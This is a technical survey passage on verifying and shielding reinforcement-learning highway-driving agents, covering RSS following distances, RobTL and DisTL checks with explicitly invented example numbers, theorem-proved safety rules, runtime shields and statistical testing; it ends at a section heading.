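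The written specification assumes that the highway has at least one vehicle and a constant number of lanes, and that all vehicles drive in the same direction. The ego car observes its surroundings at fixed intervals and keeps to its chosen action until the next observation. Other cars may act in between. For example, one could brake for half an interval and accelerate for the rest, and the ego car would observe only the result.

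The specification also suggests a formula for a safe following distance, taken from a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS):

d_RSS = max{0, v·t + ½·a_max·t² + (v + a_max·t)²/(2·b_ego) − u²/(2·b_ahead)}

Here v is the speed of the ego car, u the speed of the car ahead and t the response time. The ego car accelerates at up to a_max and can rely on braking at b_ego, while the car ahead brakes at up to b_ahead. The formula assumes that the ego car accelerates fully during the whole response time and only then brakes. It subtracts the stopping distance of the car ahead from the total distance the ego car travels before it stops.

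In the running example, t is 1 second, a_max is 3 m/s², b_ego is 5 m/s² and b_ahead is 4 m/s². An ego car driving at 25 m/s behind a car driving at 22 m/s needs a gap of 25 + 1.5 + 78.4 − 60.5 = 44.4 metres, so the example's gap of 30 metres is too short. If both cars drive at 22 m/s, a gap of 25.5 metres is enough.

The agent observes a table containing its own position and speed and those of the four closest vehicles ahead, up to a distance of 200 metres. In the multi-lane task, the table can omit the car directly ahead if four cars in other lanes are closer. It also has no row for a car approaching from behind in the next lane. Bombarda and colleagues add that the safe distance can exceed the observable distance even if the response time is close to zero. For example, a car travelling at 40 metres per second that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 267 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time for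 a stationary car first observed at 200 metres.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) report inconsistencies between the specification and the simulator, highway-env. They warn that an agent can learn unsafe behaviour if its simulator does not match the specification's assumptions. Anyone checking a supplied agent therefore has to decide whether the traffic should follow the specification or highway-env, because a result for one may not hold for the other.

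### How a user works with STARK

*STARK: A tool for the analysis of CPSs robustness* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2024) lists four parts of the tool: a specification language, a simulator, a module that computes distances and a statistical model checker. The user defines the control program, the environment, the perturbations, the distance expressions and the RobTL formulas in the specification language. The simulator produces nominal and perturbed runs from this description, and the other two parts compute distances and verdicts from the runs.

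The code repository includes a small model of a single vehicle. After loading it, the user can type `formulas` to list its formulas. The command `check boolean phi_slow_04 at 300` evaluates one of them at step 300 and returns true or false. The command `check threevalued always_slow_05 at 0` evaluates another at step 0 and can also return "unknown". Users can also call STARK's Java library from their own programs. The engine study does this with a Java program that writes its results to files, which a Python script plots.

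According to quasylab's description, the simulator starts all N runs from the same data state, whereas the definition of RobTL allows a starting distribution. This matters on the highway because all N runs will be identical if the other cars follow a fixed formula and the policy always picks the same action in the same situation.

The user can avoid this by having the environment set up the traffic. The model starts from an arbitrary data state with a flag set to 0. In the first step, the environment ignores the agent's command, draws random positions and speeds for all cars, and sets the flag to 1. Driving begins at step 1, so a formula meant for steps 0 to 40 has to cover steps 1 to 41 instead, and every perturbation needs one more step of delay.

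### The study by Betancourt and Castiglioni

Betancourt and Castiglioni modelled several instances of the highway. In each, a controller written in STARK drives one vehicle, and the other vehicles are part of the STARK environment. They used RobTL and statistical model checking to analyse the controller's safety guarantees in terms of its robustness to perturbations. They then discussed how STARK could validate reinforcement learning agents on the highway with DisTL. The study's abstract gives no perturbation sizes, thresholds, sample sizes or verdicts, so it doesn't show how well the controller drove or whether any learned agent passed a check.

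The RobTL analysis therefore concerns a hand-written controller in traffic that Betancourt and Castiglioni modelled themselves. It is not evidence about the agents the organisers trained in highway-env.

A hand-written controller is also easier to understand before any simulation. In an invented example, a controller brakes whenever the sensed gap is below the RSS distance. At speeds of 25 and 22 metres per second, a reading that is 3 metres too high changes the controller's action only if the true gap is between 41.4 and 44.4 metres. It would brake at a smaller gap despite the error, and would not brake at a larger one even with a correct reading. An engineer can see this from the rule and choose perturbations accordingly. A neural policy has no such visible boundary. The same error might change its action at 20 metres and at 90 but not in between, so the user has to run simulations to find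 out where the error matters.

### Getting data from a trained policy

A user can check a trained policy with DisTL either by recording its runs in highway-env or by rebuilding the traffic in STARK, which then calls the network at every step. Rebuilding the traffic gives the user control over every variable, but STARK is a Java tool and must exchange data with a network that normally runs in Python. This is feasible, since Bombarda and colleagues connected the supplied agents to their own formal model with a Python program and a web interface.

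A more serious drawback of rebuilding is that the new traffic may differ from the traffic the policy learned to drive in. The evolution metric could measure how much this matters, but the user would need runs from highway-env to estimate it, and could check the formula directly on those runs. Recording is therefore the better choice for DisTL.

Highway agents usually come with a script that runs them. In the HHU STUPS Group's related *Highway Environment B Model*, `python highway_agent.py test` loads a trained model and runs episodes with it. A user would add a few lines to such a script to save the data state after each decision. The weights must stay fixed, random exploration must be off, and each run must use its own random seed.

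Positions and speeds for the data state are best read directly from the simulator. The observation table, which the script already has, leaves out some cars and contains rescaled numbers. In the case study, the values lie between −1 and 1, and those of the other vehicles are relative to the ego car. If the entry for the distance ahead is 0.175 and the scale is 200 metres, the other car is 35 metres ahead, measured from centre to centre. Subtracting a car length of 5 metres leaves a gap of 30 metres. With the 100-metre scale from the example in highway-env's documentation, the same entry would give a gap of 12.5 metres.

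The simulator also moves the cars more often than the agent decides, so a log of only the gap at each decision can omit a near-collision between decisions. Adding a variable for the smallest gap since the previous decision solves this. Crashed runs stay in the log, with the crashed state repeated up to step 40.

In the multi-lane task, "the car ahead" needs a definition because a car changing lanes is partly in two lanes. Bombarda and colleagues count it as occupying both. Under the same rule, the gap is the distance to the nearest car ahead that occupies any lane the ego car occupies. This gap can fall from 60 metres to 15 in one step when another car cuts in, even if the ego car did nothing wrong. A formula that allows a few seconds for recovery is therefore a fairer test of the policy than one that limits the gap at every step.

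### Choosing penalties and formulas

Suppose a user wants to check a policy for the single-lane task and records the variables of the running example. The crash penalty covers the requirement that the ego car never collides. The gap penalty, which is the missing share of 40 metres, covers following distance. Neither penalises a driver that simply brakes and falls far behind, so the user adds a third penalty for driving more slowly than the car ahead:

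ρ_lag(d) = max{0, (u − v)/40}

A car at 18 metres per second behind one at 22 gets a penalty of 0.1.

The RSS formula could replace the fixed 40 metres in the gap penalty. For example, the penalty could be the amount by which the gap falls short of the RSS distance, divided by 50 metres and capped at 1. A gap of 30 metres then gets a penalty of 0.29 when the ego car drives at 25 metres per second behind a car driving at 22, and no penalty when both drive at 22. The fixed penalty is 0.25 in both cases, although only the faster ego car is closer than the RSS distance.

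The RSS penalty alone is too low for crashes. Once both cars are stationary, the RSS distance is only 2.4 metres, so a crashed car with no gap gets a penalty of about 0.05. Taking the larger of the RSS penalty and the crash flag corrects this. Bombarda and colleagues set a_max to 0 for cars at top speed, because these cars cannot accelerate further. With the values of the running example and a stationary car ahead, the RSS distance then drops abruptly from about 226 to 200 metres when the ego car reaches 40 metres per second. The 2021 framework requires continuous penalties, so a penalty should use the formula without this exception.

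The check below keeps the fixed gap penalty, because the earlier "safe" distribution specifies gaps but no speeds. It has three formulas:

□[0,40] target(no crash, ρ_crash, 0.02)

□[10,40] target(safe, ρ_gap, 0.1)

□[10,40] target(keeping pace, ρ_lag, 0.1)

The "keeping pace" distribution has all its probability on data states where the ego car is exactly as fast as the car ahead. The distance from this distribution is the average value of ρ_lag, so the third formula allows the ego car to be up to 4 metres per second slower on average.

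The crash formula is weaker than the case study's requirement, which allows no collisions. No finite number of random runs can prove that a random system never crashes, so the user has to choose a tolerance above 0.

### A DisTL check with invented numbers

All results in this example are invented. The user records 2,500 independent 40-second runs, about 28 hours of simulated driving, in which the network makes 100,000 decisions.

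By step 40, the last step, the ego car has crashed in 15 runs. The crash flag never returns to 0, so the crash distance is largest at this step, and the user does not need to examine the other 40 steps. The estimated distance is 15/2,500 = 0.006, so the formula's estimated value is 0.02 − 0.006 = 0.014.

Suppose the gap distance is also largest at step 40, where the runs have the gaps below. Sorting the penalties and matching them with those of "safe" gives:

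| Runs | Gap | Penalty | Penalty in "safe" | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 40 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 36 m | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 625 | 28 m | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 610 | 24 m | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0 m, crashed | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The average increase is (62.5 + 61 + 10.5)/2,500 = 0.0536. The crashes contribute only 0.0042 of this, so checking the gap formula without the separate crash formula would hardly reveal them. Since "safe" has only four values with known probabilities, the random sampling used in the published algorithm is unnecessary here.

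For the third formula, suppose the largest average of ρ_lag at any step from 10 to 40 is 0.03, which corresponds to 1.2 metres per second.

The user now has to account for random error. To reach 95% confidence for the whole check, the user can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the crash formula and 2.5% for the other two together. For 15 crashes in 2,500 runs, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit of about 0.0099 at 97.5% confidence. The other two formulas involve 31 distances each, 62 in all. Dividing their 2.5% equally among these distances, the DKW inequality limits each error to

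√(ln(2 · 62/0.025)/(2 · 2,500)) ≈ 0.041

Only the system's distribution contributes to this error, because the stated distributions are known exactly. The results are:

| Formula | Largest estimated distance | Estimated value | Lower limit of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Safe gap | 0.0536 | 0.0464 | 0.005 |
| Keeping pace | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.028 |

All three lower limits are positive, so the policy satisfies all three formulas with 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs and the same estimated distances, the error for the gap formula could have been as large as 0.065. The true distance could then have been 0.119, and the user could not have reached a verdict.

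The calculation is only counting, sorting and averaging, so a short script can do it. STARK is useful when the model is written in its language, but a DisTL check of recorded runs does not require STARK.

If the gap distance had been 0.2, the formula would have failed, and the log would show at which steps the distance exceeded the tolerance and which runs had the shortest gaps at those steps. The user could replay these runs from their random seeds to see whether the policy followed too closely or other cars made the short gaps unavoidable.

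### What RobTL would add

The DisTL check covers only the traffic and sensors that highway-env simulated during the recording. Suppose the user also wants to know how the same policy copes with a single sensor error of 3 metres, using the earlier formula:

□[0,30] (Δ(G[0,10] <ρ_gap, high@0) ≤ 0.02)

The user must be able to stop a run at any step, copy it, disturb the copy and continue, so a log is no longer enough. In highway-env, this means copying the whole simulator, including all the vehicles and any data their driving rules store. If the policy has memory, the user must copy that too. To apply the error, the script adds 3/200 = 0.015 to the distance entry in the observation table before passing the table to the network. It does not change the cars' positions in the simulator.

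A copy of the simulator normally includes the state of its random number generator, so ten copies of one run would produce the same random events. To get ten different continuations, the user has to give each copy a new seed.

With one copy per run, however, sharing the random numbers helps. The user can pair each perturbed run with the nominal run it came from and average the increases in the penalty. The true value of this average is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average over all pairings. If the same random events occur in both runs, the runs differ only because of the sensor error, so the average stays small when the error does little harm.

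This also makes the statistical error easier to control. With 2,500 pairs of runs, the DKW inequality would allow an error of about 0.085 in each of the formula's 341 distances, more than four times the threshold. The empirical Bernstein inequality does much better here, because it takes into account how little the paired increases vary. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at most

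x̄ + √(2·s²·L/n) + 7·L/(3·(n − 1))

where x̄ is the observed average of n increases, s is their standard deviation and L = ln(2/δ).

As an invented example, suppose the largest of the 341 averages is 0.008, or about 0.3 metres of lost gap, and no standard deviation exceeds 0.02. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the averages gives δ = 0.05/341 and L ≈ 9.52. The upper limit is then at most 0.008 + 0.0017 + 0.0089 = 0.0186, which is below 0.02 for every starting time and step, so the formula is true with 95% confidence.

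The method can confirm an upper limit on a distance but cannot refute one. A paired average of 0.03 would deserve attention, but sorting the penalties might still give a distance below 0.02, because the error could have made some drives worse and others better.

The perturbed runs take 31 · 2,500 · 10 = 775,000 steps. Together, the perturbed and nominal runs simulate about 243 hours of driving, almost nine times as much as the DisTL check. The result covers only one size of error in one sensor. To check weaker brakes or an error of 5 metres, the user has to simulate all the perturbed runs again, but can reuse the nominal runs if the script saved the simulator's full state at every step.

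## What other methods establish about learned highway drivers

Betancourt and Castiglioni applied RobTL to a hand-written controller, but other participants in the ABZ case study worked with trained networks. Some proved which actions are safe and checked whether a network always chooses them. Others corrected a network's actions as it drove. Researchers outside the case study have estimated how often learned agents fail or searched for situations that make a driver crash.

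### A proof for trips of any length

Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following a certain rule never hits the car ahead. They modelled two cars in one lane in differential dynamic logic, the logic for programs that control physical processes. Its central formula, [α]φ, means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. Here φ means that the gap between the cars is not negative, and α is a loop that repeats two stages any number of times:

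1. **Control.** The car ahead picks any acceleration within its limits. The ego car picks one too, but it has to brake if its choice could lead to a collision.
2. **Motion.** Both cars move according to continuous equations until one of them makes its next decision.

The car ahead can change its acceleration at any moment, while the ego car may take up to T seconds between decisions. Let b be the braking that the ego car can always achieve, and B the hardest braking of the car ahead. The theorem guarantees that the cars never collide if they start without touching and

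g > v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where g is the gap, v the speed of the ego car and u the speed of the car ahead. The right-hand side is the ego car's stopping distance minus that of the car ahead.

The proof is by induction. If the ego car can still stop in time at the start of a round of the loop, it can still do so at the end. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of rounds, with no fixed horizon. KeYmaera X checks the main proof in about 15 seconds.

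The theorem assumes that B is at least as large as b. If the ego car could brake harder than the car ahead, the cars might touch while both were still moving, even if their stopping positions were far enough apart.

The proof also gives the gap that each action requires. Suppose the ego car drives at 25 metres per second behind a car driving at 22, both can brake at 5 m/s², the ego car accelerates at 3 m/s² and T is one second:

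| Action for the next second | Gap required |
|---|---|
| Brake | more than 14.1 m |
| Keep the same speed | more than 39.1 m |
| Accelerate | more than 56.5 m |

The last figure is the RSS distance for these values, which is stricter than necessary for a car that keeps its speed.

The theorem holds for all permitted parameter values, even if the ego car's reaction time and braking vary during the drive. A second theorem covers a car approaching from behind, which the ego car avoids by accelerating. Both theorems assume that the ego car uses the true positions and speeds. If its gap sensor could read up to 3 metres too high, an engineer would have to subtract 3 metres from every reading before applying the rule.

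### Checking every decision of a network

Prebet and colleagues derived the rule from their model as a formula about the neural network's inputs and outputs. They then used NCubeV, a program that analyses a network's weights, to search for violations in all states in which braking can still prevent a collision. If there are none, the network never collides in the model, however long the trip. Otherwise, NCubeV lists every region of states in which the network breaks the rule.

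They trained two networks for this check. The first had two layers of 256 units and was trained in highway-env's usual traffic. It did not crash in 1,000 random test runs, according to the conference slides of Prebet and colleagues. NCubeV still found 14,917 regions in which the network broke the rule. Simulations in the usual traffic that started from these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which the network could have avoided by braking.

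The second network was trained differently. In each round of decisions, another car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of training runs started in states where braking could still prevent a collision. The network had only 16 units per layer because the time NCubeV needs to verify a network grows exponentially with the network's size.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
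| Cars in the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs with emergency stops ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Time for the check | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions where the network breaks the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, usual traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, emergency stops ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network's 1,000 successful runs do not contradict the 538 crashes. As with the grid agent, a crash rate of up to about 0.37% is still plausible after 1,000 runs without a crash. NCubeV also covers starting states that highway-env rarely or never generates.

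The number of regions does not measure risk, because some regions are larger or more likely than others. A network can also break the rule without crashing if the car ahead does not brake. The table therefore does not show which network is safer, especially as the second check involved more cars. That check also assumed that each car ahead is slower than the one in front of it, which rules out a pile-up.

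RobTL could have detected the failure seen in the random runs with emergency stops, but only if its user had first thought of emergency stops or weak brakes. In the first network's test, the car ahead made an emergency stop and the ego car's brakes delivered only their guaranteed minimum. Suppose a RobTL perturbation made both changes at step 0 and the penalty was the crash flag. The first network crashed in none of 1,000 nominal runs and 996 of 1,000 perturbed ones, so the estimated distance would be 0.996. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the true distance would be at least 0.98 with 95% confidence.

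The second network would probably have passed the same kind of RobTL check, since it had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops. NCubeV's search for states in which the network chose badly still led to 8,713 crashes with emergency stops. An average over random starts can be close to zero even when many such states exist.

### Differences between the specification and highway-env

Prebet and colleagues based their proof on the case study's written specification, and found that highway-env differs from it in several ways:

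| | Written specification | highway-env |
|---|---|---|
| Action "slower" | the car brakes unless it is stationary | the target speed falls, and the car may accelerate |
| Ego car's brakes | may deliver less than full braking | always deliver full braking |
| Other cars | may brake hard at any time | rarely brake hard |
| Speed limits | speeds stay between 0 and the maximum | speeds are occasionally outside this range |

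The most surprising difference is in the actions. In the supplied configuration, "slower" reduces a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller moves the car towards that target. If the car is driving at 10 metres per second and its target is 20, "slower" lowers the target to 15, so the car still speeds up. Similarly, "faster" can make a car brake if the new target is still below its current speed.

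The agents the organisers supplied use these target-speed actions, so the theorem and its rule do not apply to them. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained two networks of their own with actions that set the acceleration directly. Their counterexamples are evidence about those two networks, not about the supplied agents.

The results of any test that relies on the simulator depend on the simulated traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model was originally a model of congestion, and its cars seldom make emergency stops. The first network therefore had little chance to learn how to respond to one. If the user had recorded its runs in the usual traffic, it would have easily met the earlier DisTL limit of crashes in 2% of runs.

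Some crashes came from the simulator, highway-env, which approximates motion in short time steps using Euler's method. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and uses the speed at its start, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 25 m/s stops after 63.75 metres instead of 62.5. Errors like this can turn a near miss into a collision. While testing the second network's counterexamples, Prebet and colleagues found 181 cases in the usual traffic, and 40 with emergency stops ahead, in which the ego car crashed even if it braked fully at once. These crashes disappeared with shorter time steps, but in almost all of these cases the network's own driving still led to a crash.

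Prebet and colleagues conclude that unmodified highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. The first network's 996 crashes support this. However, the second network still broke the rule in thousands of regions after training with emergency stops, so unrealistic traffic cannot be the only cause. The network's small size may have contributed. Prebet and colleagues also acknowledge that when a model and a simulator disagree, the simulator is not always wrong. Here the written specification settled the question, but other projects may not have one.

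### Correcting the agent as it drives

A safety rule can also prevent crashes without any check of the network. Before the car carries out an action, a separate program tests whether the action is safe and replaces it if necessary. Prebet and colleagues tried two versions. Their monitor replaces every unsafe action with braking. Their shield instead picks whichever safe action the network rates highest, which may be to keep the same speed. Over 1,000 runs in each kind of traffic, the first network had these results:

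| Driver | Reward, usual traffic | Crashes | Reward, emergency stops | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.63 | 0% | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| Network with monitor | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |
| Network with shield | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |

The shield prevented all crashes without lowering the average reward in the usual traffic. In the model, the theorem guarantees this safety for any network, because the rule restricts the actions regardless of the network's output. In highway-env, the guarantee depends on how well the simulator matches the model. For example, the shield's check originally switched off when the simulator produced an impossible speed, so Prebet and colleagues had to widen the permitted range.

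Bombarda and colleagues built their safety enforcer with Asmeta, a toolset for models made of "if … then" rules. One rule replaces the agent's action with "slower" whenever the gap is at or below the RSS distance. An optional rule changes the action to "faster" when the gap is well above that distance, and another moves the car to the right when the lane there is free. A stricter version of the braking rule always assumes the ego car is at top speed and the car ahead stationary.

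They tested two kinds of agents supplied by the organisers. The normal agents earned rewards for speed and penalties for collisions, while the adversarial agents earned rewards for collisions. Each test run lasted up to 100 seconds, with one or two decisions per second. Combining the two decision rates and the different sets of rules gives these crash counts:

| Road and agent | Without the enforcer | With the enforcer |
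|---|---|---|
| One lane, normal | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 300 runs |
| One lane, adversarial | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Three lanes, normal | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Three lanes, adversarial | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Bombarda and colleagues report 210 crashes in total without the enforcer and one with it. Of the 210, 200 involved agents trained to crash. The most useful comparison for ordinary driving is the normal agent on three lanes. Without the enforcer, its crash rate was 10%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from about 5% to 18%. With the enforcer, it had no crashes in 100 runs, which is still consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3.6%. The enforcer clearly helped, but 100 runs are too few to show that crashes had become rare.

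In the one remaining crash, the four vehicles in the agent's observation table were all in other lanes. The nearest car in the ego car's own lane appeared in the table only when the ego car overtook one of them, and with one decision per second it was then too late to brake. The enforcer uses the same table as the agent, so it could not detect the car any sooner. Bombarda and colleagues ran 50 more tests with two decisions per second and observed no crashes, though they acknowledge that rare failures may remain.

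A useful driving agent must make progress as well as avoid crashes. On one lane, with one decision per second and no enforcer, the normal agent covered an average of 970 metres in 100 seconds. Under the enforcer's strictest braking rule, it covered only 80 metres. The rule soon left the ego car so far behind that it observed no car ahead. The enforcer then became inactive, and the agent slowed to a stop by itself. The enforcer with the "faster" rule raised the distance to 1,440 metres, but it replaced 40% of the agent's decisions.

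Bombarda and colleagues also used a model checker to prove properties of the enforcer before running it. One property is that the enforcer orders "slower" whenever the gap is at or below the RSS distance. This proves that the enforcer applies its rule correctly, but not that the car avoids a collision. The supplied agents' actions set a target speed, so "slower" might not make the car brake at the rate the RSS formula assumes, or at all. The evidence that the enforcer prevents collisions comes from the test runs.

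Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, look ahead in a formal model instead of using a fixed distance. At each decision, their shield works as follows:

1. The agent ranks its possible actions from best to worst.
2. The shield copies the current positions and speeds into its model of the traffic.
3. Starting with the agent's favourite action, a model checker searches for a way in which the time to collision could fall below 2 seconds before the next check.
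4. The car carries out the first action for which the search finds no such case.

The time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes. A gap of 30 metres closing at 3 metres per second gives 10 seconds. The short look-ahead keeps the search fast.

Tran and colleagues report that the shield prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads in highway-env with only a minor loss of efficiency. Their project summary gives no collision rates, so one cannot compare the size of the shield's effect with that of the Asmeta enforcer.

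The 2-second rule can also miss a dangerously small gap, because the time to collision is infinite when the gap is not closing. Suppose two cars drive at 25 metres per second, 5 metres apart. If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and the ego car starts braking equally hard one second later, the ego car needs a gap of 25 metres to avoid a crash. The shield can prevent the crash only if its model allows for such braking by the car ahead.

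A developer can also compute a shield before the drive. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for highway-env with two or three lanes. Its shields permit no risk of violating a safe distance of 20 metres over an unlimited horizon, and they took between 0.1 and 50 seconds to compute. In the example with two cars at 25 and 22 metres per second, 20 metres is enough only if the ego car brakes immediately, so the value of the guarantee depends on the speeds and braking the model allows.

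Testing a shielded agent still requires statistics. Vu (2025), in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, repeatedly simulated a trained highway agent with a formal model as its shield to look for weaknesses in both. An RSS-based shield made the agent safer. RobTL and DisTL could also evaluate a shielded agent by treating the network and its shield as one program.

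### Estimating how often an agent fails

Deep statistical model checking evaluates neural agents by counting their successful runs. In the original version, described in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a network drives a car around a racetrack on a grid. A Markov decision process represents the track and the car, the network chooses an action wherever several are possible, and a statistical model checker analyses the resulting runs. The tool treats the network as a black box, so it needs no access to the weights. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues still described verifiable guarantees for whole systems with neural networks as far out of reach.

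This approach required a formal model of the environment. PyDSMC, which Gros and colleagues presented in 2025, needs only a simulator that follows Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. The user writes a function that gives each complete run a number, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. PyDSMC then simulates runs until the confidence interval for the average is narrow enough or it reaches a limit on time or runs. It chooses the statistical method itself, but uses a sound method only if the user asks for one.

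Gros and colleagues tested PyDSMC on eight tasks, none of them in highway-env. The closest was a simplified driving task on randomly generated racetracks. The agent reached the finish in 84% of runs and hit a wall in 8% (95% interval 8% to 9%). PyDSMC needed about two minutes to estimate these and three other quantities. Estimating the crash rate to the target precision took 1,000 runs with the unsound normal method, and estimating the average reward with the sound method took 23,000.

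PyDSMC's sound methods guarantee their estimates of average reward only if the user supplies correct limits for the lowest and highest possible total reward. Gros and colleagues state that the total in the racetrack task lies between −100 and 150, but they measured an average of about 209. By their description of the rewards, an agent can earn 100 for intermediate goals and another 150 for finishing, so the upper limit should be 250. If they gave PyDSMC the limit of 150, the guarantee for the average reward does not hold. The guarantee for the crash rate is unaffected, since that rate always lies between 0 and 1.

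PyDSMC could show, for example, with 95% confidence that a highway agent's probability of crashing within 40 seconds is at most 1%. It doesn't treat perturbations specially, so to measure the effect of one, the user would have to check the agent in both the usual simulator and a modified one, then subtract the crash rates, as with PCTL.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification methods search for a run that violates a requirement, using earlier simulations to guide later ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained a network to drive an attacking car that makes the cars behind it crash. They used Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenarios, and VerifAI, a toolkit that samples scenarios and monitors the outcome.

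An attack counts as successful if two of the other cars come closer to each other than a safe distance at some moment and the attacker stays safe throughout. A temporal logic similar to STL turns this requirement into a robustness value, which is positive if the attack succeeds. The attacking network received a reward at the end of each successful run, and smaller rewards along the way for speed and progress.

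The driver under test was not a learned one. It combined adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead, with a fixed rule for changing lanes. Chang and colleagues compared the learned attacker with the cross-entropy method, which samples manoeuvres at random and gradually shifts the sampling towards the more successful ones. The table gives averages over four repetitions of 1,000 simulations:

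| Scenario | Search method | Successful attacks | Seconds per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars in one lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Line of cars in one lane | Learned attacker | 104 | 7.3 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| Several lanes | Learned attacker | 155 | 7.2 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the learned attacker is more efficient on several lanes because it succeeds in more simulations. However, its simulations take over three times as long as those of the cross-entropy method, which finds about 2.5 times as many successful attacks in the same simulation time. The learned attacker also has the advantage of not needing a manoeuvre template written in advance.

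The search is designed to favour dangerous manoeuvres, so its 528 successes in 1,000 simulations do not imply a 53% crash rate in ordinary traffic. Each success is an example that engineers can replay. A search without successes would prove little about the driver's safety. The same setup could test a learned highway driver if the user replaced the cruise control with a neural policy.

In a related approach, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) searched for changes to the environment that a policy fails to tolerate. In the running example, such a search might vary the ego car's brake strength and reaction time to find combinations that cause a crash. One could use the search to find a harmful change, then use RobTL to measure how much harm it does on average.

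Given a finite formal model of the traffic, probabilistic model checking can also calculate exactly how a specified attack on a policy's observations changes the policy's probability of failure.

### The methods side by side

The results in the rows for Prebet and colleagues' proof and for the shields depend on the real or simulated traffic staying within the limits of the model. For RobTL and DisTL, the table describes what the logics could do with a learned driver.

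| Method | Horizon | What it needs | Worst case or average | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof and network check | Unlimited | Equations of motion and the network's weights | Worst case over all states in the model | All braking and reaction times within stated limits, but no sensor errors |
| Monitor or shield from the proof | Unlimited | Equations of motion | Worst case over all states in the model | Same as for the proof |
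| Asmeta enforcer | One decision at a time | RSS formula and hand-written rules | Worst-case formula, with crash rates from test runs | Hard braking by the car ahead, through the RSS formula |
| Online model-checking shield | Until the next check | Formal model of the traffic | Worst case within the model | Only those included in the model |
| PyDSMC | One complete run | Simulator | Average over runs | None, unless the user changes the simulator |
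| Falsification | One complete run | Simulator and a requirement | Search for bad cases, with no guarantee if it finds none | The search chooses the other car's manoeuvres |
| Deviation search | One complete run | Simulator with adjustable conditions | Search for bad cases, with no guarantee if it finds none | The search chooses the change to the environment |
| RobTL | Finite, set by the formula | Simulator that the user can stop, copy and change | Average over runs at each time step | The user specifies each one |
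| DisTL | Finite, set by the formula | Simulator or recorded runs, and a stated distribution | Average over runs at each time step | None in the formula, only those present in the runs |

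## What a satisfied formula guarantees

In the invented check with 2,500 pairs of runs, the following formula was true:

□[0,30] (Δ(G[0,10] <ρ_gap, high@0) ≤ 0.02)

With every condition included, this verdict means:

With 95% confidence, if the policy's gap sensor reads 3 metres too high at any one step from 0 to 30, the distribution of the penalty max{0, 1 − g/40} is worse than in the same policy's undisturbed driving by a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.02, at that step and at each of the next ten. This guarantee covers the policy with these exact weights, driving in this version of highway-env, in traffic that starts from the distribution used for the runs.

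The 95% confidence level applies to the checking method rather than to the car. If the formula is false, the method returns "true" in at most 5% of checks. STARK's own verdicts have a weaker guarantee, because its two-valued check does not account for random error and the intervals in its three-valued check reach their stated confidence only approximately.

A DisTL formula specifies a distribution and a tolerance, where a RobTL formula specifies a perturbation and a threshold. Betancourt and Castiglioni use RobTL to analyse a hand-written controller rather than a learned policy, and they model traffic in STARK rather than highway-env.

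### A small increase from a bad start

RobTL measures how much worse a driver gets, so a bad driver can pass. Suppose a brake fault has these effects on three drivers, and the RobTL formula allows an increase in crash probability of at most 0.05:

| Driver | Crashes, nominal | Crashes, perturbed | Distance | RobTL verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 31% | 0.01 | true |
| B | 1% | 7% | 0.06 | false |
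| C | 97% | 100% | 0.03 | true |

Driver B fails even though it is by far the safest driver both with and without the fault. Driver C would pass under any fault, because its crash probability can rise by at most three percentage points.

The DisTL formula □[0,40] target(no crash, ρ_crash, 0.02) avoids this problem by limiting the crash probability directly. Its value is 0.02 − 0.30 = −0.28 for driver A and 0.01 for driver B. An ordinary confidence interval can also show that driver A crashes too often. If driver A crashes in 300 of 1,000 nominal runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its crash probability is about 27% to 33%, which excludes any acceptable crash rate.

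A user can also combine the two logics. If μ is the stated distribution, S the nominal behaviour and Sᵖ the perturbed one, the triangle inequality gives, at each step,

W(μ, Sᵖ) ≤ W(μ, S) + W(S, Sᵖ)

If a driver crashes in at most 2% of nominal runs and the fault raises its crash probability by at most 0.05, it crashes in at most 7% of perturbed runs. To have 95% confidence in the 7% limit, the user can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two checks. Checking a DisTL formula directly on the perturbed runs gives an absolute limit in one step.

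Even an absolute limit applies only up to the horizon. An hour of driving contains 90 periods of 40 seconds. If the driver had an independent 2% chance of crashing in each period, its probability of crashing within the hour would be 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or about 84%.

### What a small average can hide

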